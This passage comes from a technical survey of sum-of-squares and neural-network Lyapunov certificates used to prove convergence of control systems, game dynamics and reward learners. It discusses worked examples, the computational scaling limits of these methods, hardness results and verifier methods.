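Each step is a convex problem or a series of them, and every completed round produces a valid certificate, so the user can stop at any time. But the method needs a valid V to start from and is not guaranteed to find the best one.

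*Sequential sum-of-squares programming for analysis of nonlinear systems* (Cunis and Legat, 2022) changes all the unknowns at once. Its method replaces each product of unknowns with a linear approximation around the current guess, solves the resulting convex problem, moves some way towards the solution and repeats. In the cubic example, suppose the starting guess is γ = 0.5, c = 4, which is valid but poor. Near this point, γc is roughly 4γ + 0.5c − 2. The largest γ that keeps this approximation at most 2, with c ≥ 2, is 0.75, reached at c = 2. A second round around the new point gives γ = 1, the exact answer. Changing one unknown at a time could have stalled at the starting guess, because γ cannot rise above 0.5 while c is 4, and changing c alone does not improve γ.

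The approximation ignores the product of the two changes, so an intermediate guess may violate the true conditions, and the user has to check the final one. Cunis and Legat prove convergence only from guesses close enough to a solution. Olucak and Cunis (2026), in *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm*, added a quadratic model of the objective and a procedure for repairing invalid guesses. They could then start from obviously wrong polynomials, such as a V that was negative everywhere except at zero. V-s iteration could not start from these polynomials.

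### Enlarging the certified set

Step 3 of the iteration accepts any V that satisfies the conditions and has no preference for a large set. Biswas and colleagues show how badly this can turn out on a standard benchmark, the reversed Van der Pol oscillator:

ẋ₁ = −x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁ + 5x₂(x₁² − 1)

The original oscillator settles into a repeating loop. With time reversed, every path inside the loop runs to the origin, so the loop is the exact boundary of the region of attraction. Comparing a certified set with the loop shows how much of the region a method has missed. The plain iteration certified a set even smaller than the one from the linearised equations.

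A shape function p gives the search a direction. It is a simple positive function, usually one whose level sets are ellipses. The computer finds the largest β for which the set p ≤ β fits inside V ≤ γ, and then requires the next V to contain that ellipse as well. As the ellipse grows from round to round, it pushes the certified set outwards. The test for containment is another sum-of-squares condition with its own multiplier:

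−(V − γ) + (p − β)s₁

If this is a sum of squares, then wherever p ≤ β the second term is at most zero, which forces V ≤ γ.

One ellipse centred on the origin did much better on the oscillator but still left a large gap. The true region is lopsided, and once the ellipse nearly touched the boundary at two points, it could not grow in any direction. Biswas and colleagues therefore used several ellipses with different centres and required V to contain each of them. Their union theorem, that V then contains all the ellipses together, is elementary, but it keeps V a single polynomial, which an earlier way of combining ellipses did not. With a sixth-degree V and three rounds of three ellipses, they certified more than 99% of the true region in 840 seconds. They chose the directions of the centres by trial and error. Gulisano and Gabiccini used a milder version of the oscillator, with 1 in place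 of 5, and a single ellipse with a sixth-degree V brought the certified boundary almost exactly onto the loop.

Another example in Biswas and colleagues is closer to a learner with two resting beliefs. It has stable equilibria at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and every point to the left of the line x₁ = 0.5 converges to (0, 0). This region is unbounded, but each certified set is bounded, so the computer can always enlarge its estimate. Biswas and colleagues stopped the computation after 1,230 seconds.

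In *Estimating the Region of Attraction Using Polynomial Optimization*, Mohammadi and Peet (2017) proved that, under a smoothness condition, some polynomial Lyapunov function certifies a set as close to the true region of attraction as one likes. The theorem doesn't limit the degree of that polynomial, and they only conjectured that their search procedure converges.

### Aircraft, and a car with its driver

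Cunis and Legat compared their method with an established iterative one on two models of an airplane. The smaller model has two variables and describes fast pitching motion, while the larger has four and describes the whole longitudinal motion. Size in the table is the largest b such that every point where a fixed shape function is at most b lies inside the certified set.

| States | Degree of V | Size, sequential | Time | Size, older iteration | Time |
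|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.515 | 2.8 s | 1.514 | 10.9 s |
| 2 | 4 | 1.772 | 3.7 s | 1.760 | 48.1 s |
| 4 | 2 | 0.354 | 9.3 s | 0.353 | 113 s |
| 4 | 4 | 2.788 | 25.2 s | 2.749 | 466 s |

The degree of V affects the region's size far more than the choice of algorithm does. In the four-state model, going from a quadratic to a quartic V raised b almost eightfold.

The 25-second run ended early because of numerical problems, and its result met the main condition only to within about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Every solver of this kind works with rounded numbers, so its output is only a candidate proof. Whether a small error matters depends on which coefficient it changes. In the cubic example at γ = 0.9, the final expression is 0.2e², and an error of 10⁻⁵ in the coefficient 0.2 is harmless. A constant error of −10⁻⁵ would make the expression negative at e = 0 and invalidate the proof, so programmers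 leave the constant term out of V from the start.

Olucak and Cunis tested their method on a seven-state model of the F/A-18 fighter aircraft and its flight controller. It finished in 52.5 seconds after 19 rounds. An alternating method had not converged after 100 rounds and 277 seconds, and its V was still far from the safe set they wanted it to approximate. Run times rise steeply with the number of states. The same program took 0.2 seconds for a robot arm with two links, which has four states, and about 97 minutes for one with twelve links.

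Gulisano and Gabiccini used a seven-state model that couples a car travelling at 90 km/h to a human driver, who looks ahead, predicts how far the car will be from the intended line, and steers back after a delay of 0.2 seconds. They computed a quartic V in about five minutes for each of two cars. Evaluating V once is then enough to test a starting condition, such as a sudden sideways push. When they simulated the full car model on two slices through the seven dimensions, the certified set matched the true safe set closely for sideways speed and turning rate, and less closely for position and heading.

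The real car's dynamics are not polynomial, because a tyre's sideways force levels off as the tyre slips more, which a polynomial cannot reproduce. Gulisano and Gabiccini fitted cubics to the force up to 95% of its peak and added a condition that keeps every certified path within the fitted range. The proof applies to the fitted model, which has some error even within that range.

A reward learner based on the Bradley-Terry model has the same problem, since σ also levels off. Near zero, σ(t) is about 1/2 + t/4 − t³/48. For a reward difference of 1, this cubic predicts that people pick the better option 72.9% of the time, compared with 73.1% under the model. For a difference of 3, it predicts 69% instead of 95%. A certificate based on the cubic would either cover only starts from which the reward differences stay small or need an extra term to bound the error.

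### When nobody knows the target

The engineers in these examples can put the equilibrium at zero, whereas a reward learner's designer does not know θ*.

The designer does not always need to know θ* exactly. The rule ė = −e + e³ depends only on the error, so the proof by hand holds for any θ*, and the learner recovers from any start less than 1 away from θ*. A designer who knows only that θ* is between 3 and 4.5 can start the learner at 3.75 and be sure it will recover, because the initial error is at most 0.75.

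In general, though, the learning rule depends on the estimate and the target separately. A certificate can then treat θ* as an extra variable that stays still. V becomes a function of both θ and θ*, and further multipliers restrict the proof to the set of targets the designer considers possible. For an invented example, suppose that a learner interprets corrections well while its estimate is moderate and poorly when it is extreme:

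θ̇ = −(θ − θ*)(1 − θ²)

If the target θ* is between −1 and 1, a learner that starts anywhere in that range will reach it, but the squared error is not enough to prove this. When θ* = 0.5, the level sets of the squared error are intervals centred on 0.5, and they must stop short of 1, where learning stalls. They therefore certify only starts between 0 and 1, even though a learner that starts at −0.9 also recovers.

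A function that changes shape with the target does better:

V = (θ − θ*)²/(1 − θ²), which changes at the rate V̇ = −2(θ − θ*)²(1 − θθ*)/(1 − θ²)

V grows without limit as θ approaches 1 or −1, so its level sets can fill the whole interval. V̇ is negative if 1 − θθ* is positive, and this follows from

1 − θθ* = ½(θ − θ*)² + ½(1 − θ²) + ½(1 − θ*²)

The first term is a square. The other two are the limits on θ and θ*, each multiplied by the constant ½. This V is a ratio of polynomials, but multiplying by its positive denominator leaves a polynomial condition that the usual software could check. One proof thus covers every start and every target between −1 and 1, so the designer can use it without knowing which target is right.

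The proof does not cover targets outside the set. If θ* is really 1.2, a learner that starts at 0 moves up to 1 and stays there. The designer also needs a model of how feedback depends on θ*, that is, of how people with different values would respond to the same behaviour. Cunis and Legat cite work by Cotorruelo and colleagues that uses sums of squares to compute sets that depend on a reference, the value a controller is set to track. An engineer who changes the reference knows its new value, but a reward learner's target is unknown, so it would need a set of starts that works for all possible targets at once.

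### Contraction analysis

Another approach leaves the target out. Contraction analysis compares two copies of a learner that start from different estimates and receive the same feedback, and asks whether the gap between them shrinks. Let J(θ) be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the learning rule with respect to the estimate. Suppose that for some c > 0,

yᵀJ(θ)y ≤ −c‖y‖²

for every direction y and every θ in a convex region that no path leaves. Then after time t, the gap between any two paths in the region is at most exp(−ct) times its original size.

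One can also measure the gap, e, with a weighted distance. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) uses the function eᵀPe, where P is a fixed positive definite matrix. If this one function proves that the linearised motion is stable along every path, then all paths converge to each other. The paper applies this result to a family of rules by which players in a game shift towards strategies with higher payoffs.

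When the learning rule is polynomial, yᵀJ(θ)y is a polynomial in θ and y, so sums of squares can prove the condition. For the cubic learner J = −1 + 3e², and

1 − 3e² = (1 − 3r) + 3(r − e²)

On the set e² ≤ r, both terms are nonnegative as long as r is at most 1/3, so the constant multiplier 3 proves contraction for errors below about 0.577. The true region of attraction is larger, because contraction is a stricter condition than recovery. Errors starting at 0.8 and 0.9 both recover, but the one at 0.8 shrinks faster at first, so the gap between them widens before it closes. Using a measure of distance that varies with the error can certify more of the true region.

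Learners that fit comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model suit the method well. Their Jacobian is the negative Hessian of the loss. Reversing a person's answer turns xᵢ into −xᵢ, which leaves each term σ′(θ·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ of the Hessian unchanged, so the proof of contraction is the same whatever people answer. If 60 of 100 people prefer the first of two options, learners that start with reward differences of −3 and 3 both approach 0.41, or −0.41 if an attacker reverses every answer. Contraction shows that the end point doesn't depend on the starting point, but it is not evidence that the end point is correct.

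The method can still bound the damage from bad feedback without reference to θ*. If corrupt answers change the learning rule's output by at most W, and the learner contracts at rate c, its estimate ends up within W/c of where honest answers would have taken it. In the earlier case of 99 people who agree, one who doesn't and a penalty of strength 0.01, reversing the dissenter's answer gives W = 0.01, and c is at least 0.01. The estimate can therefore shift by at most 1, and it actually shifted by 0.22.

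The assumption that both copies of a learner receive the same feedback is hard to satisfy when the data depend on beliefs, because two copies of a robot with different beliefs act differently and so receive different corrections. The analysis then has to include this effect in the learning rule, and the effect may push the copies apart. A contracting region holds at most one equilibrium, since two equilibria would never approach each other. The learning rule of the seller who could settle on producing either 1 unit or 2, depending on early luck, therefore cannot be contracting over the whole range of its beliefs. Learners whose rewards contain an arbitrary constant also fail to contract, unless their designer measures the gap between copies in a way that ignores the constant.

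### Certificates for learners in games

The largest body of sum-of-squares results for learning dynamics comes from economics. *Stability Beyond Minty* (Höhener and Bichler, 2026) studies firms that sell the same product, each knowing only its own cost. The firm with the lowest price gets the whole market. A strategy assigns a price to each possible cost, and the learner adjusts the strategy's slopes on two, three or four segments. In the simplest market, with two firms, costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and demand that doesn't depend on price, each firm charges (1 + cost)/2 at equilibrium.

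Proofs that such learning converges usually rely on the Minty condition, which requires that the learning direction never point away from the equilibrium. For ordinary gradient learning, this means that the squared distance to the equilibrium never rises. Höhener and Bichler showed with exact arithmetic that the condition fails in at least 37 of 81 games. They then searched for a Lyapunov function for each game under three versions of the learning rule, 243 cases in all. The solver reported success in every case, including those where the Minty condition fails. For ordinary gradient learning, a quadratic V was always enough. When the Minty condition fails, V can therefore have stretched or tilted ellipsoids as its level sets, even though the spheres of ‖e‖² don't work. This should matter to anyone who uses ‖e‖² as the Lyapunov function for a reward learner, as Mehta and colleagues did.

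Höhener and Bichler do not count the solver's success as a proof because the solver works with rounded numbers, so they require separate checks of the reconstructed polynomials. In six cases their program had rounded the required rate of decrease to zero, which allows V to stay constant. In another 15 the rate was below 10⁻⁵, so small that numerical errors could matter. An exact solution with a positive rate would prove that V decreases from every permitted start, and that a noisy version of the learner with suitably shrinking steps converges with probability one.

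The method builds V around an equilibrium known in advance. All the firms also share one pricing rule, so the result describes a procedure for computing an equilibrium and would not cover firms that learn separately.

*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) shows how to certify that a game is monotone without using an equilibrium. A polynomial game is monotone if yᵀJy is never positive, where J is the Jacobian of the players' combined gradients. A strict version of this inequality guarantees a single equilibrium and is also the condition for contraction when every player follows its own gradient. Deciding whether a polynomial game is monotone is computationally hard in general, so the paper sets up a series of semidefinite programs that grow in size and power. It proves that almost every monotone game is certified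 at some finite stage. For a game that fails, another program finds the closest game that can be certified at a chosen stage. A designer who can alter the learning rule might use the same idea to find a small change that provably makes the effect of the starting belief fade.

Monotonicity is too strong a condition for games with several stable outcomes, where the starting point determines which one the players reach. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) studies such games, including Stag Hunt, in which two players do best if both take a risk but can also settle on playing safe. It finds the boundaries between regions of attraction from quantities that stay constant along each path. Where such a quantity exists, the boundary is exact and no search for V is needed, but most learning rules have no such quantity.

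### The gap for reward learners

In reward learning, the closest use of sums of squares certifies that a robot's position converges, rather than a learner's beliefs. In *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues (2024) infer a person's cost function from demonstrations, such as recorded hand movements. They restrict the search to sum-of-squares polynomials that also serve as Lyapunov functions for the robot, because many cost functions fit the same movements. A robot that acts on the inferred cost then provably reaches the target state from every starting position. The target is a known place, and the guarantee would hold even if the inferred cost differed from the person's true cost.

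There appears to be no published sum-of-squares certificate for the path of a reward learner's own estimate. The certificate that Bose and colleagues computed for a simple reward learner bounds the learner's long-run average loss under attack but does not identify a region of attraction. To compute one, somebody would first have to write down, as a polynomial with known error, how people's corrections depend on both what the learner believes and what those people really want, whereas aircraft engineers already have equations of motion supported by decades of flight tests. Size alone does not explain the gap, because a learner with three reward features would need a V in three variables, or six if the three components of θ* are variables too, and both counts are lower than in the F/A-18 model.

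## Why sum-of-squares certificates stay small, and what extends them

The robot arm with twelve links has 24 state variables, and its certificate took about 97 minutes to compute. A reward model for a language model can have billions of parameters. Faster computers will not make up the difference, because the matrices used in a sum-of-squares proof grow much faster than the number of variables.

### How fast the matrices grow

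To write a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables as zᵀQz, the computer lists in z every product of powers of the variables up to degree d. There are C(n+d, d) such products, the number of ways to choose d things from n + d, and Q has one row for each. Zheng, Sootla and Papachristodoulou (2020) describe the size of Q as a fundamental computational challenge in *Block Factor-width-two Matrices*.

With a cubic learning rule and a quartic V, the rate of change V̇ = ∇V·f has degree 3 + 3 = 6, so d = 3. The table gives the size of Q and the memory needed to store it at 8 bytes per number, counting each symmetric pair of entries once.

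| Variables | Rows in Q | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1.7 kB |
| 10 | 286 | 0.3 MB |
| 30 | 5,456 | 119 MB |
| 50 | 23,426 | 2.2 GB |
| 100 | 176,851 | 125 GB |
| 1,000 | about 168 million | about 112 million GB |

For large n the number of rows is roughly n³/6, so doubling the number of variables multiplies the rows by about 8 and the memory by about 64. The solver also has to match every coefficient of the polynomial, which for degree 6 means C(n+6, 6) equations, or 8,008 for 10 variables and about 32 million for 50.

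The first row of the table covers a robot that learns the weights of three reward features. The simple reward learner that Bose and colleagues tested under attack has 30 features, and Q grows from 5,456 rows to 39,711 if the 30 components of θ* become variables too. Language models would need a Q far larger than any in the table. Even if developers train only the final layer of a reward model, that layer usually has thousands of weights, and 4,000 weights would require more than 10 billion rows. A billion parameters would require about 1.7 × 10²⁶ rows.

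These figures assume that the estimate changes continuously. Most learners move in steps, so the certificate has to show that V(θ + αg(θ)) is smaller than V(θ). Substituting the update into V multiplies the degrees of V and g. With a quartic V and a cubic g, the condition has degree 12 instead of 6, and for 10 variables Q has 8,008 rows instead of 286. A quadratic V would bring the degree back to 6, but it may certify a much smaller set.

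### Limits that a faster computer would not remove

Size is a practical obstacle, but there is also a theoretical one. Deciding whether a cubic system returns to its equilibrium is NP-hard, a result Ahmadi first published in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) and presented again with Parrilo in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013). Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always answer the question in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

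The proof uses gradient descent and starts from a logic puzzle. Each clause of the puzzle lists three statements, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes exactly one statement true in every clause. Ahmadi and Parrilo translate the puzzle into a quartic loss that is zero at the origin. If the puzzle has no solution, the loss is positive everywhere else, and gradient descent reaches the origin from every start. Each solution adds a line of points where the loss is also zero, and gradient descent that starts on this line doesn't move. A fast test for recovery would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is a standard hard problem. The same construction proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether every start in a given ball converges to the equilibrium, which is what the designer of a reward learner would want to know.

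NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as the number of variables grows, so a particular learner may still be easy to certify. If errors near the equilibrium shrink exponentially, this is always easy to prove by solving a set of linear equations. The proof guarantees recovery from some neighbourhood of the equilibrium but doesn't give the neighbourhood's size.

A further difficulty is that a system may recover from every start and have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found a simple example:

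ẋ = −x + xy and ẏ = −y

While y is above 1, x grows. If y starts at 10, x becomes about 810 times larger before it shrinks, and this factor rises exponentially with the starting value of y. The level sets of a polynomial can't stretch that far, so no polynomial can certify stability. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves that no ratio of polynomials can either, although log(1 + x²) + y² can.

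This example matters only if we want to cover starts arbitrarily far away. If V = x² + ky², then V̇ = −2x²(1 − y) − 2ky², which is negative away from the origin whenever y is below 1. A large enough k therefore certifies any start with y between −1 and 1. More generally, Ahmadi and Parrilo cite a theorem of Matthew Peet that guarantees a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded sets if errors near the equilibrium shrink exponentially.

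Without exponential convergence, a polynomial may fail even close to the equilibrium. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives an example of degree seven. Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that this could not happen when all terms of the system have the same degree. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved the conjecture with a cubic system in two variables, and the proof checker Lean has verified their main result. In their system the state circles the origin, and its distance r from the origin depends on the angle φ:

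dr/dφ = r(−1 + 5 cos 2φ)

Each full turn divides the distance by about 535, but within a turn it can first grow 34-fold. Liu and Fitzsimmons used Fourier analysis to prove that no polynomial of any degree has level sets of the shape this motion requires. A ratio of polynomials does:

(x² + y²)·((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵

Sum-of-squares software could check this function after multiplying through by the denominator, so the result is less of an obstacle if the search includes ratios.

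A learner that follows the gradient of a polynomial loss avoids the problem, because its excess loss is a polynomial that decreases whenever the learner is moving. The learners in the hardness proof avoid it too. They have a quartic Lyapunov function whenever they recover, but it is hard to decide whether the quartic is positive.

For other learning rules, a failed search doesn't show how far to raise the degree of V. Ahmadi and Parrilo constructed cubic systems in two variables that need a V of arbitrarily high degree. They also found a system that has a polynomial V, but none of the same degree that satisfies the sum-of-squares conditions. Another of their examples, whose paths stretch out in eight directions, has no V of degree 6 or less, but a search at degree 8 succeeds. That search takes little computation because the system has only two variables. With 50 variables and a cubic rule,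 a V of degree 8 would require a matrix with about 3.5 million rows.

### Reward models that are not polynomial

The method also requires a polynomial learning rule, which neural networks don't have. Applying it to a network means replacing the network with a polynomial and bounding the difference between them.

Even the σ of the Bradley-Terry model is hard to approximate with a polynomial. Its Taylor series around zero converges only for reward differences smaller than π in size, so adding terms doesn't help at a difference of 4. A polynomial fitted to a wider range does better, but its degree has to rise as the range widens. In a deep network, the degrees multiply from layer to layer. If a cubic replaces the nonlinear function in each of ten layers, the output has degree 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

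The bound on the approximation error then enters the certificate in the same way as bad feedback of the same size. If the true rule differs from the polynomial by at most δ, the true V̇ can exceed the computed one by up to δ‖∇V‖. For the cubic learner with δ = 0.1, every start where the learner's error is below 0.94 in size provably ends with an error of about 0.10 or less. The certificate can't show that the learner's error reaches zero unless the approximation becomes exact at the equilibrium.

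### Cheaper conditions on the matrix

Sampling starting points avoids the large matrices, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability. Other methods keep the full proof and reduce the computation it requires.

Requiring Q to be positive semidefinite accounts for most of the computation. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) replaces this requirement with stricter conditions that are faster to check. In a DSOS program, Q must be diagonally dominant, which means that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This turns the search into a linear program. An SDSOS program allows the rows and columns to be rescaled first, which leads to a second-order cone program. This is harder to solve than a linear program but much easier than a semidefinite one. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming*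 (2019) describes the results as feasible but possibly suboptimal. Any certificate that these programs find is valid, but they may find a smaller region than the full method would, or none.

SDSOS programs in effect allow only squares of expressions with at most two terms, so they reject (x + y + z)² even though it is a square. If the user first introduces u = x + y + z as a variable, the polynomial becomes u² and passes. The outcome depends on the choice of coordinates, and the user does not know in advance which will work.

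Zheng and colleagues developed a compromise. They divide the rows of Q into blocks and write Q as a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each of which involves only two of the blocks. Two blocks give back the full method, and blocks of one row give SDSOS. They timed a typical step in estimating a region of attraction, proving that a ball lies inside a set defined by a polynomial of degree 6:

| Variables | Rows in Q | Full method | 10 blocks | 50 blocks |
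|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 165 | 8.9 s | 7.8 s | 4.3 s |
| 10 | 286 | 97 s | 62 s | 29 s |
| 12 | 455 | 802 s | 402 s | 231 s |
| 13 | 560 | 1,536 s | 848 s | 378 s |

Every run produced a certificate, so the only possible drawback of the blocks here was missing a better answer. They cut the running time by a factor of about four at 13 variables. But the full method takes 16 times as long with 13 variables as with 10, so a fourfold speedup allows only one or two more variables.

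On a harder problem, using many blocks severely weakened the bound. Zheng and colleagues looked for the best provable lower bound on a quartic polynomial in 20 variables. The full method proved a lower bound of 0.87 in 489 seconds. Four blocks gave the same bound in 252 seconds, ten gave 0.11 in 98 seconds, and 50 gave −1,910 in 28 seconds. The last result is worse than the obvious lower bound of zero, which holds because the polynomial is defined as a sum of squares. At 25 variables, the full method ran out of memory, but four blocks still produced a useful bound in 33 minutes.

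The best choice of blocks depends on the problem. For a 50-by-50 matrix of random quadratic polynomials, Zheng and colleagues sought the smallest number that makes the matrix positive semidefinite everywhere when added to its diagonal. The problem's natural division into blocks gave the same answer as the full method, 919.8, in 71 seconds instead of 488. SDSOS took 3.3 seconds and gave 961.7, about 5% worse. In their estimates for the Van der Pol oscillator, the certified region shrank as the blocks became finer, and was smallest when each block was a single row.

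### Sparse problems and better solvers

Some problems can be split into smaller ones without any loss. If most entries of Q are zero and the others follow a chordal pattern, then Q is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of small positive semidefinite matrices. For example, if 100 parameters form a chain and every term of the condition involves at most three consecutive parameters, then 98 matrices with 20 rows each can replace one with 176,851 rows. However, V must respect the same pattern, which limits its shape.

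Reward learners seldom have this structure. A comparison changes the estimate through θ·x, which combines every feature on which the two options differ. Zheng and colleagues made their 20-variable polynomial unsuitable for sparse methods by adding one term, the square of the sum of all the variables. One comparison between options that differ in every feature has much the same effect. Sparse methods would be better suited to a robot whose user corrects one feature at a time.

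Better solvers have helped more steadily. Olucak and Cunis compared their sequential method with coordinate descent, which improves one group of unknowns at a time, on robot arms of increasing length:

| Links | State variables | Sequential method | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |
| 6 | 12 | 29 s | 42 s |
| 9 | 18 | 505 s | 1,478 s |
| 12 | 24 | 5,812 s | 36,668 s |

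The time saved grows with size, from about 13 seconds at 12 variables to more than eight hours at 24. However, the certificates apply to quadratic approximations of the arms' motion. Olucak and Cunis also note that the underlying semidefinite solver still limits the method. Doubling the number of variables from 12 to 24 multiplied the method's running time by about 200. If each further doubling did the same, 48 variables would take about two weeks and 96 about seven years.

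### Certificates whose size does not depend on dimension

For one important group of learners, the length of the convergence proof doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because the proof uses only a few inequalities that hold for a whole class of losses.

The standard class consists of losses that are smooth and strongly convex, which means that their curvature in every direction lies between two positive numbers, m and L. Let e be the distance vector from the minimum of such a loss J to the current estimate. Every loss in the class satisfies

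(m + L) e·∇J ≥ mL‖e‖² + ‖∇J‖²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the squared error to

‖e − η∇J‖² = ‖e‖² − 2η e·∇J + η²‖∇J‖²

With η = 2/(m + L), substituting the lower bound for e·∇J cancels the ‖∇J‖² terms and leaves an upper bound of ((L − m)/(L + m))²‖e‖². The squared error is therefore a Lyapunov function on the whole space. The argument uses only ‖e‖, ‖∇J‖ and e·∇J, so it does not depend on the number of coordinates.

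A computer can search for such proofs automatically. *Design of First-Order Optimization Algorithms via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Preciado, 2018) shows that the search requires only a 2-by-2 matrix for gradient descent and a 3-by-3 matrix for Nesterov's method, a faster variant that also uses the previous step. The paper then treats the step size as an unknown and uses sums of squares to choose it. *Lyapunov Functions for First-Order Methods* (Taylor, Van Scoy and Lessard, 2018) gives a semidefinite program that has a solution if and only if some quadratic Lyapunov function of a given form proves the chosen rate in every dimension. If the program has no solution, no such function exists, whereas a failed sum-of-squares search usually leaves the question open.

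Performance estimation instead looks for the worst loss in the class. *Analysis of Optimization Algorithms via Sum-of-Squares* (Tan, Varvitsiotis and Tan, 2019) explains how this becomes a finite problem. The algorithm uses only the loss's values and gradients at the points it visits, so it is enough to search over those numbers, subject to conditions which ensure that some loss in the class produces them. The matrix now grows with the number of steps analysed but still not with the number of parameters. The paper also shows that the resulting proofs are sum-of-squares proofs of the simplest kind. They are small because the unknowns are products of a few vectors instead of the vectors' coordinates.

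The Bradley-Terry loss with a linear reward and a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² belongs to the class. The penalty makes m at least μ, and because σ′ never exceeds 1/4, L is at most μ plus a quarter of the greatest squared length of a feature difference. With μ = 0.01 and differences of length 1 or less, we can use m = 0.01 and L = 0.26. Gradient descent then multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most 0.926 per step, so from any start, at least 99% of that distance is gone within 60 steps. This holds whether there are 3 features or 4,000. As in contraction analysis, it also holds whatever answers people give, so the minimum may still be far from θ*.

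Without the penalty, m can be zero, and the theorems for convex losses bound the excess loss after a given number of steps instead of the distance. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (Yoon, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds such bounds and converts the proofs into Lyapunov functions. Its examples include monotone problems, where the update need not be the gradient of any loss, so the method could in principle cover learners whose beliefs shape their data. But the solutions of a monotone problem form a single convex set, so the method still excludes the seller who may settle on either of two outputs.

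Deep reward models are excluded for a similar reason. A simple example is the reward a·b·x, where x is a single feature, the correct weight is 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)². The loss is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1. If it were convex, it would also be zero halfway between them, at a = b = 0, but the loss there is 1 and the gradient is zero. Gradient descent with small steps converges to this point from every start with a = −b. Larger networks have the same kind of symmetry, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the output.

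The dimension-free proof can still work locally. If the curvature stays between a positive m and L throughout a ball around a minimum, the squared distance to that minimum falls from every start in the ball, so no path leaves it. The proof is still only a few lines long for a billion parameters, but using it requires bounding the curvature at every point of a billion-dimensional ball. It also fails in the example with a and b, where no positive m exists because the loss does not change along the curve ab = 1.

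## Neural networks as Lyapunov functions and how they are verified

V can be a neural network instead of a polynomial, in which case it is called a neural Lyapunov function. A network can take shapes that no polynomial can, and the learning rule may contain functions like the σ of the Bradley-Terry model, or even another network. Training at best makes V meet Lyapunov's conditions at the training points, so a second program, the verifier, has to prove that V meets them everywhere else.

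### Training against counterexamples

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a neural Lyapunov function in 2018 to enlarge the region in which a system is known to be safe. In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao trained one together with a controller, the formula that turns a machine's state into motor commands. Wang and Fazlyab (2024), in *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control*, give the loss behind this approach. For an error e that changes at the rate ė = f(e), it is the average over sampled points of

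V(0)² + max(0, −V(e)) + max(0, V̇(e))

The three terms penalise V for being nonzero at the target, negative elsewhere, or increasing along a path. However, a network that outputs zero everywhere has zero loss. Chang and colleagues ruled this out by adding the term (‖e‖ − αV(e))², which makes V grow with distance from the target. Wang and Fazlyab object that a poorly chosen term of this kind can give V's level sets a different shape from the true region of attraction, making the certified set small.

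*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) avoids both problems. It defines V as (N(e) − N(0))² plus a positive quadratic function, where N is a network, so V is positive away from the target whatever the network's weights are. The loss is based on a count of grid points. A point counts only if V falls there and at every other grid point where V is no higher, so the count directly measures the size of the largest usable level set.

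A loss of zero still says nothing about the points in between. In six dimensions, a violation confined to a cube 1% as wide as the region fills a trillionth of its volume, and random samples would almost certainly miss it. Training therefore usually alternates with a search for violations:

1. Train V on a set of sampled points.
2. Have a verifier look for a point anywhere in the region that violates the conditions.
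3. If it finds one, add that point to the training set and go back to step 1.
4. If it proves that no such point exists, stop, because V is now a certificate.

The loop is not guaranteed to end. The network may never fit all the points, or the verifier may run out of time on a correct V.

### How a verifier covers infinitely many points

A satisfiability solver assumes that some point in the region violates the conditions and tries to derive a contradiction. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* compares two such solvers. Z3 is exact but handles only polynomials, whereas dReal also handles functions such as tanh and sine but works to a numerical tolerance. If dReal rules out a violation, there is none, but a violation it reports may be a point that only comes close to violating the conditions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier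 alpha-beta-CROWN*, attribute the poor scaling of such solvers to their limited use of graphics processors and parallel computation.

Mixed-integer programming suits networks made of ReLU units, which output max(0, z). Each unit is either on or off, and once the settings are fixed, V is linear. The solver searches over settings and states together for the maximum change in V, and if that maximum is negative, V always falls. A network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ settings, about 10¹⁵, although the solver can discard many at once. The method also needs a learning rule made of linear pieces. Adding quadratic terms to V generally makes the problem nonconvex and slower to solve, according to *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026).

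Bound propagation, the method used by the verifier α,β-CROWN, is less exact but can handle larger problems. It breaks the expression for V̇ into elementary operations, encloses each between two linear functions, and combines these into an upper bound on V̇ over a whole box of states. If the bound is negative, V falls everywhere in the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes, where the bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

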